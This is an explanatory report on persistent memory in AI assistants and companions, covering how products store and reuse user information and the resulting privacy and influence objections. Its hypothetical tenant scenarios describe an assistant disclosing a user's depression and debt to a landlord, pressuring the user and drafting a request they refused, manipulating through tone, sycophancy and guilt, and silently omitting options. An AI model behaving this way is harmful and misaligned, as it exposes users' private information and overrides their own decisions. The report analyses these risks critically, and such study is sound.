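# Persistent memory in AI assistants and companions: privacy and influence on users

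## How AI systems remember their users

Persistent memory is information about a user that an AI system keeps after a conversation ends and can use in later ones. If a user mentions once that they don't eat meat, the system can suggest vegetarian recipes months later. The best-known general-purpose assistants, which people use mainly for tasks and information, all have persistent memory now: ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Copilot (Microsoft). So do companions, which are products for friendship, romance or emotional support. The best known is Replika.

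Persistent memory is convenient, but critics object that it carries information out of the setting in which the user gave it and gives the system influence over the user. How serious these objections are depends a good deal on what the products store and when they use it, so this report first explains how memory works.

### From conversation to stored text

A language model, the program that produces an assistant's answers, keeps nothing by itself from one conversation to the next. Training fixes its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and chatting with it almost never changes them. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, point out that this holds even within a single conversation: with every new message, the application sends the model the earlier messages again, or a summary of them. Persistent memory stretches the same device across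 conversations. The company stores text about the user outside the model, and its software puts some of that text back into the model's input the next time. (Companies may also train future models on users' chats, where settings allow it, but that is a separate process from memory.)

In the first step, extraction, software reads the conversation and records whatever looks worth keeping. Sometimes the user asks for this ("remember that I work nights"), and sometimes the system does it unprompted. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of five commercial products using invented users, found that this distinction is not always clear. Copilot stored 39.8% of the personal details planted in ordinary conversations, but 65.1% when the details were in a pasted document that happened to contain words like "remember" and the user only wanted the text rewritten or summarised. The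 two sets of conversations also differed in length and form, so the cue words may not account for the whole gap. Extraction can also introduce errors. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks where to buy a sponge cake for a friend, and a system that wrongly concludes the allergy has gone and stores that mistake, which then affects every later recommendation.

The notes are stored under the user's account in something like a conventional database. Loomba and Leong observe that legal duties of access, correction and deletion therefore apply to them much as they would to other personal records. The notes may be a list of single sentences, a set of short files, or a running description of the person.

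The software can then select which stored memories to send to the model. One common method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, so that a request for dinner ideas brings up a note about gluten even though the request never mentioned it. A product can also skip selection and add one fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation. In *PersistBench*, a set of tests for harmful uses of memory, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) infer that assistants usually do this, based on leaked system prompts, the hidden instructions that precede a user's first message.

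Insertion is the step where memory begins to affect answers, and a little notation helps here. Let M = {m₁, m₂, …, mₙ} be the stored memories, each a short statement about the user, and let q be the new question. In the simplest case the model receives

p = [M, q]

which means nothing more than the text of the memories followed by the text of the question. The model then produces an answer y with a probability that depends on the whole of p, written y ~ f(· | p). Where the software selects, a subset of M takes the place of M. Either way the user has typed only q, while any statement in the inserted text can alter y, whether or not it has anything to do with the question.

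Deleting a remembered fact can be difficult because it may be stored in several places. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it. To remove a fact, users must delete the memory and the chat, along with any file or connected app that contains it, and the change can take time to spread. Google similarly tells users who want to remove a fact that Gemini found in a connected app to delete the chats and disconnect the app, because either one alone can supply the fact again.

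### The designs in use

OpenAI began with saved memories, short notes stored as separate entries. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's account of the feature's development, dates them to April 2024. ChatGPT wrote these notes during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The notes did not change over time, so after July the entry still described the trip as upcoming. Entries could also contradict each other. Thurrott, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI's example of a user whose list held both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle".

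In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past chats as well as saved memories. A background process that OpenAI named "dreaming" read the chat history and picked out context that users had not asked it to keep. This process supplemented the saved memories for a year, until a much-expanded version became the foundation of ChatGPT's memory on 4 June 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*). OpenAI reports gains on its own tests of recall, preference-following and timeliness. It also cut the computing needed to serve free users about fivefold, which made it practical to offer them the system.

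Memory synthesis is a background process that reads past chats and writes or revises a description of the user. It can automatically change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". A saved memory usually comes from one remark, which the user can find and dispute, but a synthesis draws on many conversations, so a sentence in it may have no single source. OpenAI lets users read and correct a memory summary, but says the summary may omit details that ChatGPT can use.

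Anthropic has recently moved partly away from synthesis. Claude's earlier memory was a synthesis that the system updated every 24 hours, and some business customers still have that version. Anthropic introduced the current design in August 2026 in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Claude now saves short files on individual topics during the conversation, and the user can open, edit or delete each one.

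Some assistants can also separate memory by project. In Claude, each project (a workspace for related chats and documents) has its own memory, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. ChatGPT offers a project-only setting that prevents chats inside a project from drawing on chats outside it, and vice versa. Of the designs on the market, this comes closest to keeping the parts of a person's life separate, but it works only for people who sort their conversations into projects beforehand.

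Google's Personal Intelligence lets Gemini use Gmail, Google Photos, and the user's search and YouTube history, so Gemini's memory can include facts the user never told it. ChatGPT can also use connected email.

Companion memory has a different emphasis. According to Replika's *Profile Information*, the app usually remembers a user's tastes and hobbies and the friends and family they mention. A second Replika help page describes a Memory tab that shows some memories and a deeper system that uses patterns across the whole conversation history to gradually build a profile of the user's personality. The company recommends letting memory run automatically and removing memories only when necessary.

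### How the five products differ now

Memory is on by default in all five products, at least for ordinary personal accounts. The evidence for ChatGPT and Replika is the audit by Jarin and colleagues. Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* covers Gemini and distinguishes memory of past chats (on unless the user opts out) from Personal Intelligence (off until the user opts in). Google extended memory of past chats to free accounts outside Europe in February 2026 (9to5Google, 2026). In November it added a page where users can read what Gemini has stored (Keverenge, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, 2026).

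| Product | Default | What feeds the memory | What the user can inspect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files, connected apps | A summary that may omit details; sources under some answers | OpenAI, Jarin and colleagues |
| Claude | On for Free, Pro and Max plans; off for Team and Enterprise | Chats, and tasks in Cowork (Claude's workspace for longer jobs) when it runs in the cloud | Each stored topic, in full | Anthropic |
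| Gemini | Past chats on; connected apps off | Past chats, plus any Google apps the user connects | A summary by category, officially for US subscribers only | Google, Android Central, Keverenge |
| Copilot | On wherever Microsoft offers it | Chats, plus activity in Bing, Edge and MSN | A list of saved memories | Microsoft, Microsoft |
| Replika | On | Profile, chats, manual entries, patterns in the conversation history | A Memory tab that shows part of the whole | Replika, Jarin and colleagues |

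The companies differ most clearly in how they handle sensitive subjects. By default, Claude stores nothing about health, race, religion, politics, gender identity and "similar areas", so a user who wants it to remember a gluten allergy has to switch that on. It never stores a few kinds of information, including criminal history, immigration status and financial account numbers, even on request. Microsoft says it designed Copilot to filter out health, political views and personal attributes such as age and sexual orientation, except in an optional health feature that has its own profile. Gemini's memory can include health, as Ellis (2026) noted in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* after reading the new summary. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save health details unless the user asks.

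That last statement is hard to reconcile with the audit. Jarin and colleagues gave two invented users 83 personal details each, mentioned the details in ordinary conversations without asking the product to remember anything, and then deleted the chats so that only persistent memory remained. They counted a detail as stored if it appeared on the product's memory page or if the product could recall it when asked. ChatGPT had kept 80.7% of the details, including 91% of those about health. Either the training failed in these conversations or it does not cover everything that the background process writes. Claude kept the least, 31.3%, but that included every financial detail. The researchers collected data in June and July 2026, before Anthropic and Microsoft changed their products in August, so the figures for Claude and Copilot describe earlier versions.

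Most of these filters do not screen out financial information. Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft lists debt among its examples of sensitive topics, although many people are more reluctant to discuss an overdraft than their blood pressure.

### A letter to a landlord

Suppose a tenant uses one assistant for everything. In January the tenant asks about the side effects of an antidepressant and mentions a diagnosis of depression. In March the tenant asks how to pay off $6,000 of credit-card debt, and in May about cheap vegetarian dinners. In November the heating fails, and the tenant opens a new chat to ask for help with a letter to the landlord.

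If the assistant has stored all three facts and inserts everything it has, the model receives something like this (the wording is invented, and each company uses its own format):

> Information about the user:
> m₁: The user has a diagnosis of depression and takes an antidepressant.
> m₂: The user owes $6,000 on credit cards and is trying to pay it off.
> m₃: The user is vegetarian.
>
> Request (q): Help me write to my landlord. The heating has been off for nine days.

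A good letter gives the date the heating failed and asks for a repair by a certain day. It needs none of the three memories. If the tenant were instead asking to pay December's rent late, the debt would be relevant, and it could belong in the letter if the tenant chose to include it. A fixed rule such as "never mention money to a landlord" would therefore not work. Pulipaka and colleagues define cross-domain leakage as a remembered detail from one part of life wrongly shaping an answer about another, and they do not count the use of a relevant detail as leakage.

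The contents of M depend on the product's design. Under Claude's default settings, m₁ should be missing, while m₂ and m₃ may well be present, and much the same is true of Copilot. If the tenant had kept the budgeting inside a Claude project, m₂ would be missing too. A synthesis might hold no separate entries, only a sentence saying that the user has had a hard year, with depression and money worries. A model reading that sentence would see a connection between the two that the tenant never made.

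### Disclosure, pressure and manipulation

Things can go wrong with the letter in three ways, which call for different evidence and different remedies.

Surprising disclosure is the simplest harm. An assistant drafts a tenant's message to a landlord and writes, "As I am currently managing depression and some financial difficulties, the lack of heating has been especially hard." The tenant, in a hurry, sends it, and the landlord learns two things that came up in conversations about medicine and budgeting. The harm is that the information reached the landlord, not that the assistant changed the tenant's mind. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity addresses this kind of harm, holding that privacy is kept when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared. In a milder case, the tenant notices the sentence and deletes it, but is left wondering what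 else the assistant has stored.

An assistant can use what it remembers to pressure a user without sharing the information with anyone. For example, an assistant that remembers a tenant's $6,000 debt might tell them that somebody with that much debt should ask for a rent reduction and forget about the repair. The tenant declines, but the assistant suggests it again and then writes a draft asking for the reduction anyway. The assistant does this openly, and its reason may even be fair, but it is still using the remembered debt to make refusing harder than it should be.

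Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of giving reasons. For example, the assistant could adopt a tone fitted to the tenant's diagnosis and say that these disputes are exhausting and rarely succeed, and that it may be kinder to oneself to let the matter drop. This could persuade a person with depression for reasons unrelated to whether the landlord would fix the boiler. The tenant would then give up and believe the decision was their own.

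An assistant can use memory to influence a user's decision without manipulating them. If a tenant proposes to withhold rent and the assistant, remembering the tenant's debt, warns that eviction costs would add to it, the warning may change the tenant's decision, but it offers a reason the tenant can weigh and reject. The boundary between pressure and manipulation is less clear. A companion that answers "I thought you trusted me" when the user wants to ask somebody else for advice is applying pressure openly, but it is also using guilt instead of giving a reason.

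Under these definitions, influence need not be intended. Advertisements are meant to influence people, and Microsoft says that personalised advertisements in Copilot may draw on chat history and saved memories. But influence can also arise unintentionally from training or design. Language models tend towards sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement, and storing users' beliefs gives the models more to agree with. Pulipaka and colleagues call this memory-induced sycophancy and treat it as an unintended effect of memory. For example, an assistant that has stored a tenant's remark that "landlords never listen" may treat it as established fact in a later answer and so discourage the tenant, though no one intended this.

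The measures developers use to judge memory can push in the same direction. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a test that rewards the model for correctly using what it knows about the user. The test is sensible, but a model tuned on such rewards alone could plausibly learn to bring up personal details whenever it has them, unless other tests penalise it for doing so where they do not belong. Replika's users supply a similar reward when they upvote a correct recollection, which the company tells them helps reinforce it. Even if each upvote is a sincere response to feeling known, together they may produce a companion that brings up personal matters because doing so earned approval before.

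## The case for assistants that remember

Companies that make assistants defend persistent memory mainly on practical grounds. When OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to past chats in April 2025, it promised users that "you won't need to repeat yourself as often" (quoted in Gaertner's *A Durable Synthesis of You*, 2026, an essay critical of how companies sell memory). *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026) includes the corresponding complaint, "I have to explain who I am every single time", among the questions people ask when choosing a product.

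Executives also describe larger aims. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants AI that can "get to know you over your life", according to The Independent's *ChatGPT now remembers everything you say to it*. In Microsoft's *Your AI Companion*, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, writes that Copilot "remembers not just what you said, but who you are". Readers who doubt that software will ever know who somebody is can still find the practical arguments persuasive.

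### Repetition and long projects

Anthropic offered Claude's memory to business teams in September 2025, a month before it reached individual subscribers, to help with work that goes on for months. According to *Bringing memory to Claude* (2025), sales teams can keep a client's background across several deals, and product teams can keep a specification from one round of work to the next. Without memory, someone has to paste or retype the background into each new chat, and the assistant can't use any details they leave out.

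Users may not know which details matter. OpenAI gives the example of an underwater photographer who asks what equipment would allow automatic flash exposure. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a long general checklist and leaves the photographer to work out which parts are compatible. When it remembers the camera, the waterproof housing and the two models of flash, it recommends a particular trigger and warns that a single trigger probably won't work with both flashes. OpenAI chose the example to show the feature at its best, but the second answer would save the photographer some work and might prevent them from buying the wrong part.

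Google extends the argument to email and photos. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), a Google vice-president, describes queuing at a tyre shop without knowing the right size for the family minivan. Gemini suggested one set of tyres for daily driving and another for all weathers, based on family road trips to Oklahoma it had found in Google Photos. It then read the number plate from a picture, which Woodward could not have typed in because he did not know it.

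*Personalize-then-Store* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that people need continuity on different topics. One person develops recipes over months and asks about travel once, while another spends months planning a honeymoon and only occasionally asks what to cook. The researchers tested memory systems on 20 invented users. When the software was told exactly which conversations belonged to long projects and ignored the rest, a memory of limited size kept substantially more of what later tasks needed. The methods they tried for guessing which conversations to keep brought only small gains. The result supports continuity, but it also suggests that an assistant can serve a long project better by storing less of everything else.

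### Advice that fits the person

Good general advice can be bad for the person who asked. Fasting, for example, carries little risk for a healthy adult but can be dangerous for someone with an ulcer. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, measured how often such differences matter. They used data donation, in which users export their chat histories and give them to researchers. The 1,252 donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan supplied 202,590 ChatGPT conversations, of which 15,555 concerned health.

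Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, score the safety of ChatGPT's answers without any information from the user's earlier conversations. The model then rescored the answers in 5,657 health conversations where the user had previously revealed something relevant, this time with a profile compiled from that history. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe now looked unsafe for the person asking. The share rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, depending on the country. Ratings of fitness advice changed most. It had looked like one of the safest kinds of advice, but with the profiles, the model rated between 55% and 68% of fitness conversations high-risk.

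This is good evidence that ignoring a user's circumstances can endanger them, because the users and their illnesses were real, but it is weaker evidence that memory would protect them. The scores are a model's estimates of risk, not records of harm, and the model may rate risk higher just because it has read a list of illnesses. More importantly, in the high-risk cases the researchers examined, users had usually already disclosed the crucial fact, sometimes in the same conversation. ChatGPT used such facts to adjust its tone and content but did not add a warning or suggest seeing a doctor. Storing a fact therefore does not ensure that the assistant will use it to protect the user.

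Good financial advice also depends on a person's circumstances. A suggestion to invest spare cash may suit many people but not a tenant with $6,000 of credit-card debt. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Vasu and colleagues (2025) added up to five facts about an invented user to requests for health and financial advice, to test whether this context made the answers safer. For highly vulnerable users, the safety score rose from 3 to almost 4 on a seven-point scale, while scores for other users changed little. Even the improved answers scored about a point lower when the evaluator knew the user's full circumstances.

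*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) reports large gains when eight models that accept both images and text were given the user's background. Without it, the models tended to give stock advice, such as consulting a professional. The gains were largest on two measures of how well an answer reasoned from the user's own situation. No model can do that without knowing the situation, so the test's design partly guarantees the result.

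The argument for memory is that, although users could supply all this context themselves in every new chat, they forget to mention the ulcer or do not realise that it has any bearing on a question about fasting.

### When forgetting is dangerous

The safety argument for memory is strongest when a warning sign and a dangerous request appear in separate conversations. A user may describe despair one evening and the next day ask a question that looks harmless on its own. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a specially trained model that writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of risk. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises.

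OpenAI tested the change on simulated high-risk cases spread over several conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so these gains do not show how often the model still answered unsafely. The company had also changed the model's training, so the notes may not account for the whole improvement.

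OpenAI says it did not design safety summaries for personalisation or as general long-term memory. An assistant can keep a note that a user recently talked about suicide without keeping a description of their hobbies, family and finances. So the danger of forgetting is a strong reason to keep some memory, but not a full profile.

Forgetting can also hurt in less dramatic ways. A user who thinks of a companion as a friend may be distressed when it forgets something important, and the companion app Nomi advertises short- and long-term memory "for seamless conversations". An outdated memory can be just as painful. In *Building Personal Intelligence*, Google's technical account of the system Woodward used, Venkatachary (2026) warns that Gemini might suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner.

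### OpenAI's evaluation of Dreaming

OpenAI tested its June 2026 memory system against three goals: carrying useful facts into later chats, following the user's preferences, and staying current. It compared the new system with its 2024 and 2025 systems.

For the first goal, OpenAI used the test mentioned earlier, which rewards correct use of a fact about the user. A test of preferences might check whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. To test whether memory stayed current, OpenAI used questions whose right answer changes over time. For example, someone back from Singapore might ask for a takeaway that is still open.

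The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that the score for factual recall rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 67.9% with the 2025 system and 82.8% with the 2026 one. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and the one for staying current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%. These are large improvements, although the newest system still failed about one recall prompt in six.

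The recall test estimates how likely the assistant is to use a stored detail when a request calls for one. Users also need to know how likely it is to use one when the request doesn't call for it, which the test doesn't measure.

Suppose that 100 of a user's 1,000 requests call for a stored detail. An assistant with 82.8% recall uses the detail in about 83 of them. If it also brings up a stored detail in 10% of the other 900, it makes 90 unwanted mentions, more than the useful ones. The figures of 100 and 10% are invented, but recall doesn't count unwanted mentions, so the score would be the same with none or hundreds.

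OpenAI recognises that an assistant with a good memory should sometimes avoid mentioning what it remembers. Its examples of preferences include "don't bring up Stan again". But a user can give that instruction only after the assistant has brought up Stan unwelcomely, or if they foresee that it will.

### Whether better recall satisfies users

A high recall score also does not show that users are better off. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) compared recall with satisfaction in a four-month experiment. Forty people, 37 of them women, chatted with an AI diary companion and rated each session. The researchers randomly assigned each session to one of seven memory set-ups. The simplest gave the model a summary of earlier conversations, and the other six added past messages to that summary, either directly or through a search.

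Accuracy on standard recall tests ranged from 19.7% with the summary alone to 70.1% with the whole history, but satisfaction hardly changed. Every set-up's average rating was within less than 0.06 standard deviations of the rating for the summary alone, measured against each user's usual variation.

A likely explanation is that the model seldom used what it could recall. With the whole history available, it correctly answered 78.8% of direct questions about things users had alluded to, but it mentioned only 7.9% of those facts in its ordinary replies. One user planned to relax with music that Luke had recommended, and Luke replied with general good wishes. When asked directly, the same model named the artists. Luke ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model. Newer models picked up such references more often, but more history did not consistently help them either.

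In 48 sessions where users had referred to an earlier conversation, ratings were 0.56 standard deviations higher when Luke's reply showed that it remembered. Luke's unprompted mentions of the past did not reliably raise ratings, and the eight badly timed ones were associated with ratings about half a standard deviation below the user's average. The samples are small, and the researchers did not randomise how well Luke used its memory. Still, the pattern fits the gap in OpenAI's test. Users seem to care about when a memory comes up as well as whether the system has it.

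The experiment suggests that, at least for a diary companion, a summary satisfies people about as well as a complete history. It cannot show whether users prefer memory to no memory, because every set-up included a summary. Satisfaction also differs from benefit, since a warning about fasting may irritate someone with an ulcer and still protect them.

### The argument from consent

Defenders of memory can argue that, even if it does not benefit everyone, people value privacy and convenience differently, and each user should decide whether to trade one for the other. Someone with a chronic illness may reasonably want advice that always takes it into account. Without memory, that person would have to disclose the illness to the company repeatedly anyway. Woodward similarly argues that Google can personalise Gemini without the user's email and photos going to another company, because Google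 already holds them.

The companies mainly argue that users can view, correct and delete what an assistant remembers, and can switch memory off. Anthropic called Claude's memory "fully optional" when it launched the feature. Microsoft says that Copilot's users can edit or delete memories at any time, and Google leaves connected apps off until the user turns them on. If the controls work as described, users who understand them and leave memory on have accepted the remaining risk, and removing the feature to protect them would be paternalistic.

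This argument assumes that users know memory is on and can see what the assistant has stored. Memory of past chats is on by default in all five products described earlier, so someone who has never opened the settings page has not chosen to accept a risk. ChatGPT's summary of what it has stored is incomplete, and users cannot easily predict the rest from their own chats because, as Gaertner observes, the stored text is partly the system's interpretation of what they meant.

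The controls must also work, and audits, rather than company announcements, should determine whether they do. Venkatachary lists missed corrections among Gemini's known faults. For example, a user says they do not usually eat steak, and a week later Gemini suggests a steakhouse. Users also need some idea of how bad the consequences could be. Fortune (2026) points out that an intruder in one Google account could reach information gathered from several services, a larger loss than a user might expect from turning on a chatbot feature.

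Finally, the risk must be the user's own. Venkatachary describes Gemini concluding from a receipt for concert tickets that a user likes heavy metal, when the tickets were a birthday present for the user's brother. That mistake is harmless, but people also ask assistants about a sister's miscarriage or a friend's debts. Users can accept a risk to their own privacy but not to that of the sister or friend, who may not know the memory exists and has no settings page for deleting it.

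## The privacy and influence objections

Suppose a man asks an assistant how to support his sister after a miscarriage. The sister might not mind, although nobody asked her. She would probably mind if, three months later, the assistant mentioned the miscarriage in a message it drafted to the whole family. Contextual integrity, the theory behind the privacy objection, can explain this difference. A theory that sorts facts into private and public cannot, because both cases involve the same fact about the same person.

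### Privacy and its settings

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argued that each setting has norms about what information is appropriate to reveal there and where it may go next. She drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that different goods belong to different spheres, each with its own rules of distribution. Money, for example, may properly buy a car but not a court verdict. Similarly, a doctor may share a patient's symptoms with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. Nissenbaum (2007) points to confidentiality in law and medicine as a long-standing example of such norms.

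The 2004 article was about public surveillance, which gathers facts that people have already shown to passers-by. So from the start, Nissenbaum rejected the idea that people lose all claim over information once they share it. Even *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique of the theory, acknowledges that the theory can explain why people keep a privacy interest in what they have told a trusted third party. This matters for assistants because users type in much of the information themselves.

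Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow of information by five features: its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person it is about), the type of information, and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which it passes. People may pass on information in confidence, in exchange for a service, or because a court orders it. A change in any one feature can make a proper flow improper. In the example of the tenant whose assistant mentions depression in a letter about broken heating, several change at once:

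| Feature | January: a question about side effects | November: the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The tenant | The tenant in name, though the assistant chose the detail |
| Recipient | The assistant and the company that runs it | The landlord |
| Subject | The tenant | The tenant |
| Type of information | A diagnosis of depression | A diagnosis of depression |
| Terms | To get advice about a medicine | None that the tenant set; the letter was only to get a repair |

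The type of information does not by itself determine whether an assistant should use it. If the tenant were asking permission to keep an assistance animal, the diagnosis might be the whole reason for the request. A ban on using health information would keep that reason out of the letter, but a general permission would let the diagnosis into the letter about the heating, where it does not belong. In the miscarriage example, the brother shared information about his sister, and he may not be free to waive the terms on which she told him.

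*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a test for models with memory, with landlords among the recipients. A language model labelled personal details as necessary or inappropriate for each task from the viewpoints of three kinds of people, ranging from strict about privacy to unconcerned. The researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. This is sensible in a test, because a model shouldn't lose marks for breaking a disputed norm. But users also face the disputed cases, where the theory gives less guidance. A critic can appeal to the purpose of the setting, but people may disagree about that too.

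A defender of memory could also reply that nothing has gone wrong until the letter goes out. The company has held the diagnosis since January, so nobody new has received it by November. Nissenbaum would answer by pointing to roles, which she lists among the key elements of her theory. A doctor who lives in a patient's building should not mention the patient's depression at a residents' meeting, even privately to the patient, because the doctor learned of it as a doctor and would be speaking as a neighbour. An assistant moves between such roles many times a day.

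### Consent to storage and consent to use

In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) rejects the argument that people who use a website have agreed to how it handles their information. The equivalent argument about AI memory is that someone who leaves it on has agreed to what follows. Nissenbaum argues that clearer privacy policies cannot make this reasoning sound, because it assumes that people can understand everything relevant to their choice when they make it. She wants norms for each setting that limit what a site may collect, with whom it may share the information, and under what conditions.

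Memory strengthens her point because the uses come so long after the choice. In January the tenant could know that the assistant might store the diagnosis, but not that the heating would fail in November or that the model would treat the diagnosis as relevant to a boiler. Permission to keep a record is not permission for every use of it, just as patients who let a clinic keep their notes have not agreed to let the receptionist read them out to callers.

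Defenders reply that an assistant that asked permission before using each memory would be unbearable, and that the tenant can consent to the letter by reading it before sending it. Reading the letter lets the tenant consent to the sentence about depression, but not to what the assistant left out or toned down. If the assistant dropped a firm deadline because it remembered the debt, the tenant sees only a polite letter and has no reason to suspect that another version was possible.

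### One memory in place of many

Before AI assistants, a clinic would have held the tenant's diagnosis, a bank the debt, and a recipe app the vegetarian dinners. Few people arranged this for privacy. The information stayed separate because organisations did not pool their records and acquaintances forget things. An assistant that keeps all of it in one memory removes this separation without anyone deciding to remove it.

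Joshi (2025), in *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, warned that assistants gave users no reliable way to stop a medical disclosure in one conversation from appearing in a work email, where it might reveal a disability to an employer. She wanted users to be able to tell an assistant to use health conversations only for health advice. Separate project memories now partly allow this, but they separate information by conversation rather than by subject, so a health detail mentioned in passing during a work project stays in that project's memory.

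Connecting one app can remove boundaries between several services at once. According to Google's description in spring 2026, someone who connected Gmail to get more personal answers from Search's AI Mode also opened it to Maps, Shopping, News, Flights, Hotels and Translate. Disconnecting Gmail later did not delete information already saved in the user's Search history.

Pooling also produces information that nobody disclosed. Nissenbaum (2019) compares data to a food chain, in which companies infer higher-order facts from lower-order ones, and asks whether the norms for the original data are enough to govern the inferences. The same question applies to memory synthesis. If an assistant links the tenant's depression to the debt, it creates new information for which the tenant never set any terms.

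An assistant sometimes needs to carry information from one part of a user's life to another. If a user with an ulcer asks about fasting in a conversation about fitness, the assistant should take the ulcer into account. Contextual integrity allows this because the advice goes back to the person it concerns and serves their health. The objection is that storing everything in one memory makes proper and improper transfers equally easy, and leaves a language model to tell them apart with every request.

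### From memory to influence

Keeping everything a user tells an assistant secret would answer most of the privacy objection, but not the objection about influence. The assistant knows a great deal about the user, while the user knows little about how it chooses its words, and each conversation can widen this gap. Memory could therefore give the assistant influence over the user.

One objection is that memory lets an assistant tailor its arguments to the user. An assistant that favours settling a dispute could stress the cost of a fight to a tenant who worries about money, and the unpleasantness to one who hates conflict. Both arguments might be true. Without memory, the assistant would have to guess which would work, or ask the tenant questions first.

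An assistant with memory can also repeat users' opinions back to them, and a user who has forgotten stating an opinion cannot tell this repetition from independent agreement. Suppose a tenant is 60% sure that the landlord will ignore a letter, and believes the assistant is an independent adviser who is twice as likely to agree with a true claim as with a false one. Agreement from such an adviser should raise the tenant's confidence to 75%, because odds of 3 to 2 become 6 to 2. But if the assistant is only repeating a stored remark of the tenant's, it would agree whether or not the claim was true, so the tenant should stay at 60%.

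Shared history is another source of influence. Months of useful help with a budget can lead a user to trust an assistant's views on tenancy law more than they should, especially if the assistant refers to their past work together. A good memory also looks like attentiveness, which people reasonably value in a friend, but remembering what a user has said does not make an assistant right about the law.

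Finally, an assistant's memory may reveal when a user is easiest to sway. Joshi imagines an assistant that has learned that she craves chocolate when stressed and has back-to-back meetings on Wednesdays, so it adds chocolate to her shopping list with a joke. She suggests personalised assistants may soon do this, and many people would enjoy it, but a confectioner would also pay well for the same information. A companion's memory might similarly reveal that a user feels loneliest late on Sunday, which is a good time both to offer comfort and to sell a subscription.

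Like sycophancy, this influence could arise without anyone planning it. Experiments are needed to test whether it occurs and how strong it is, because a plausible way of influencing users may have little effect in practice.

### Persuasion, help and manipulation

Much of this influence would be harmless or welcome, so the objection needs a way to pick out the bad kind. Manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, but philosophers disagree about whether it must also be hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue in *Online Manipulation* (2019) that it must. They say a manipulator covertly exploits weaknesses in how somebody makes decisions, whereas a persuader openly offers something to consider. Robert Noggle's account in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) does not require secrecy. He says a manipulator tries to move a person's beliefs, desires or emotions away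 from the standards the manipulator thinks they should meet, for example by inducing guilt that the manipulator knows is unwarranted.

Noggle's view fits companions better, since a user may recognise "I thought you trusted me" as pressure and still feel guilty. But his definition depends on what the manipulator thinks, and it is unclear whether a language model has such thoughts. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) by looking at how an AI system's output influences people. They count the influence as rational persuasion if it relies on relevant facts and sound reasoning, and as manipulation if it exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information.

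Ordinary help can be hard to classify because it often consists of leaving things out. An assistant that remembers a user is vegetarian and lists only vegetarian dinners has narrowed the user's choices by a standard the user already holds. An assistant that remembers the tenant's debt might list ways to get the heating fixed and silently omit any that cost money, such as hiring a solicitor. The list would be accurate and the assistant would have exploited no bias, but it would have made a decision that belonged to the tenant, who might have thought a solicitor worth the money. The assistant could return that decision to the tenant by explaining that the list leaves out paid options because of the debt.

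A rough test is whether the influence would still work if the user knew how the assistant had used its memory. A warning that eviction costs would add to the debt would easily pass, but flattery chosen to suit an insecurity usually would not. The test is imperfect, since guilt can work on people who see through it, and it does not settle whether tailored arguments are acceptable. A single conversation may not show whether an adviser chose the explanation the listener was most likely to understand, as a good doctor would, or the one the listener was least able to resist, as a bad salesman would. The difference would show up over many conversations if the adviser kept reaching the same conclusion whatever the facts.

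Defenders of memory can fairly compare an assistant to a family doctor, who also knows a patient's history and fears. There are two reasons to worry more about the assistant. One is scale, as one company's model may advise hundreds of millions of people. The other is that the companies behind assistants have customers besides the user, while doctors have professional duties to their patients and, in most places, rules limit what drug companies may pay them.

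### The advertising business

An advertisement is worth more when it reaches someone likely to buy, and a long, candid conversation can reveal more about whether someone is likely to buy than a search query can. Companies that sell advertising therefore gain from remembering more and keeping people talking. Roytburg (2025) reported an expert's prediction that chatbots designed to prolong conversations would be the next step after Meta's decision to use chats for advertising. Companies that sell subscriptions have a similar but weaker incentive, since customers may hesitate to leave an assistant that has stored a year of information about them.

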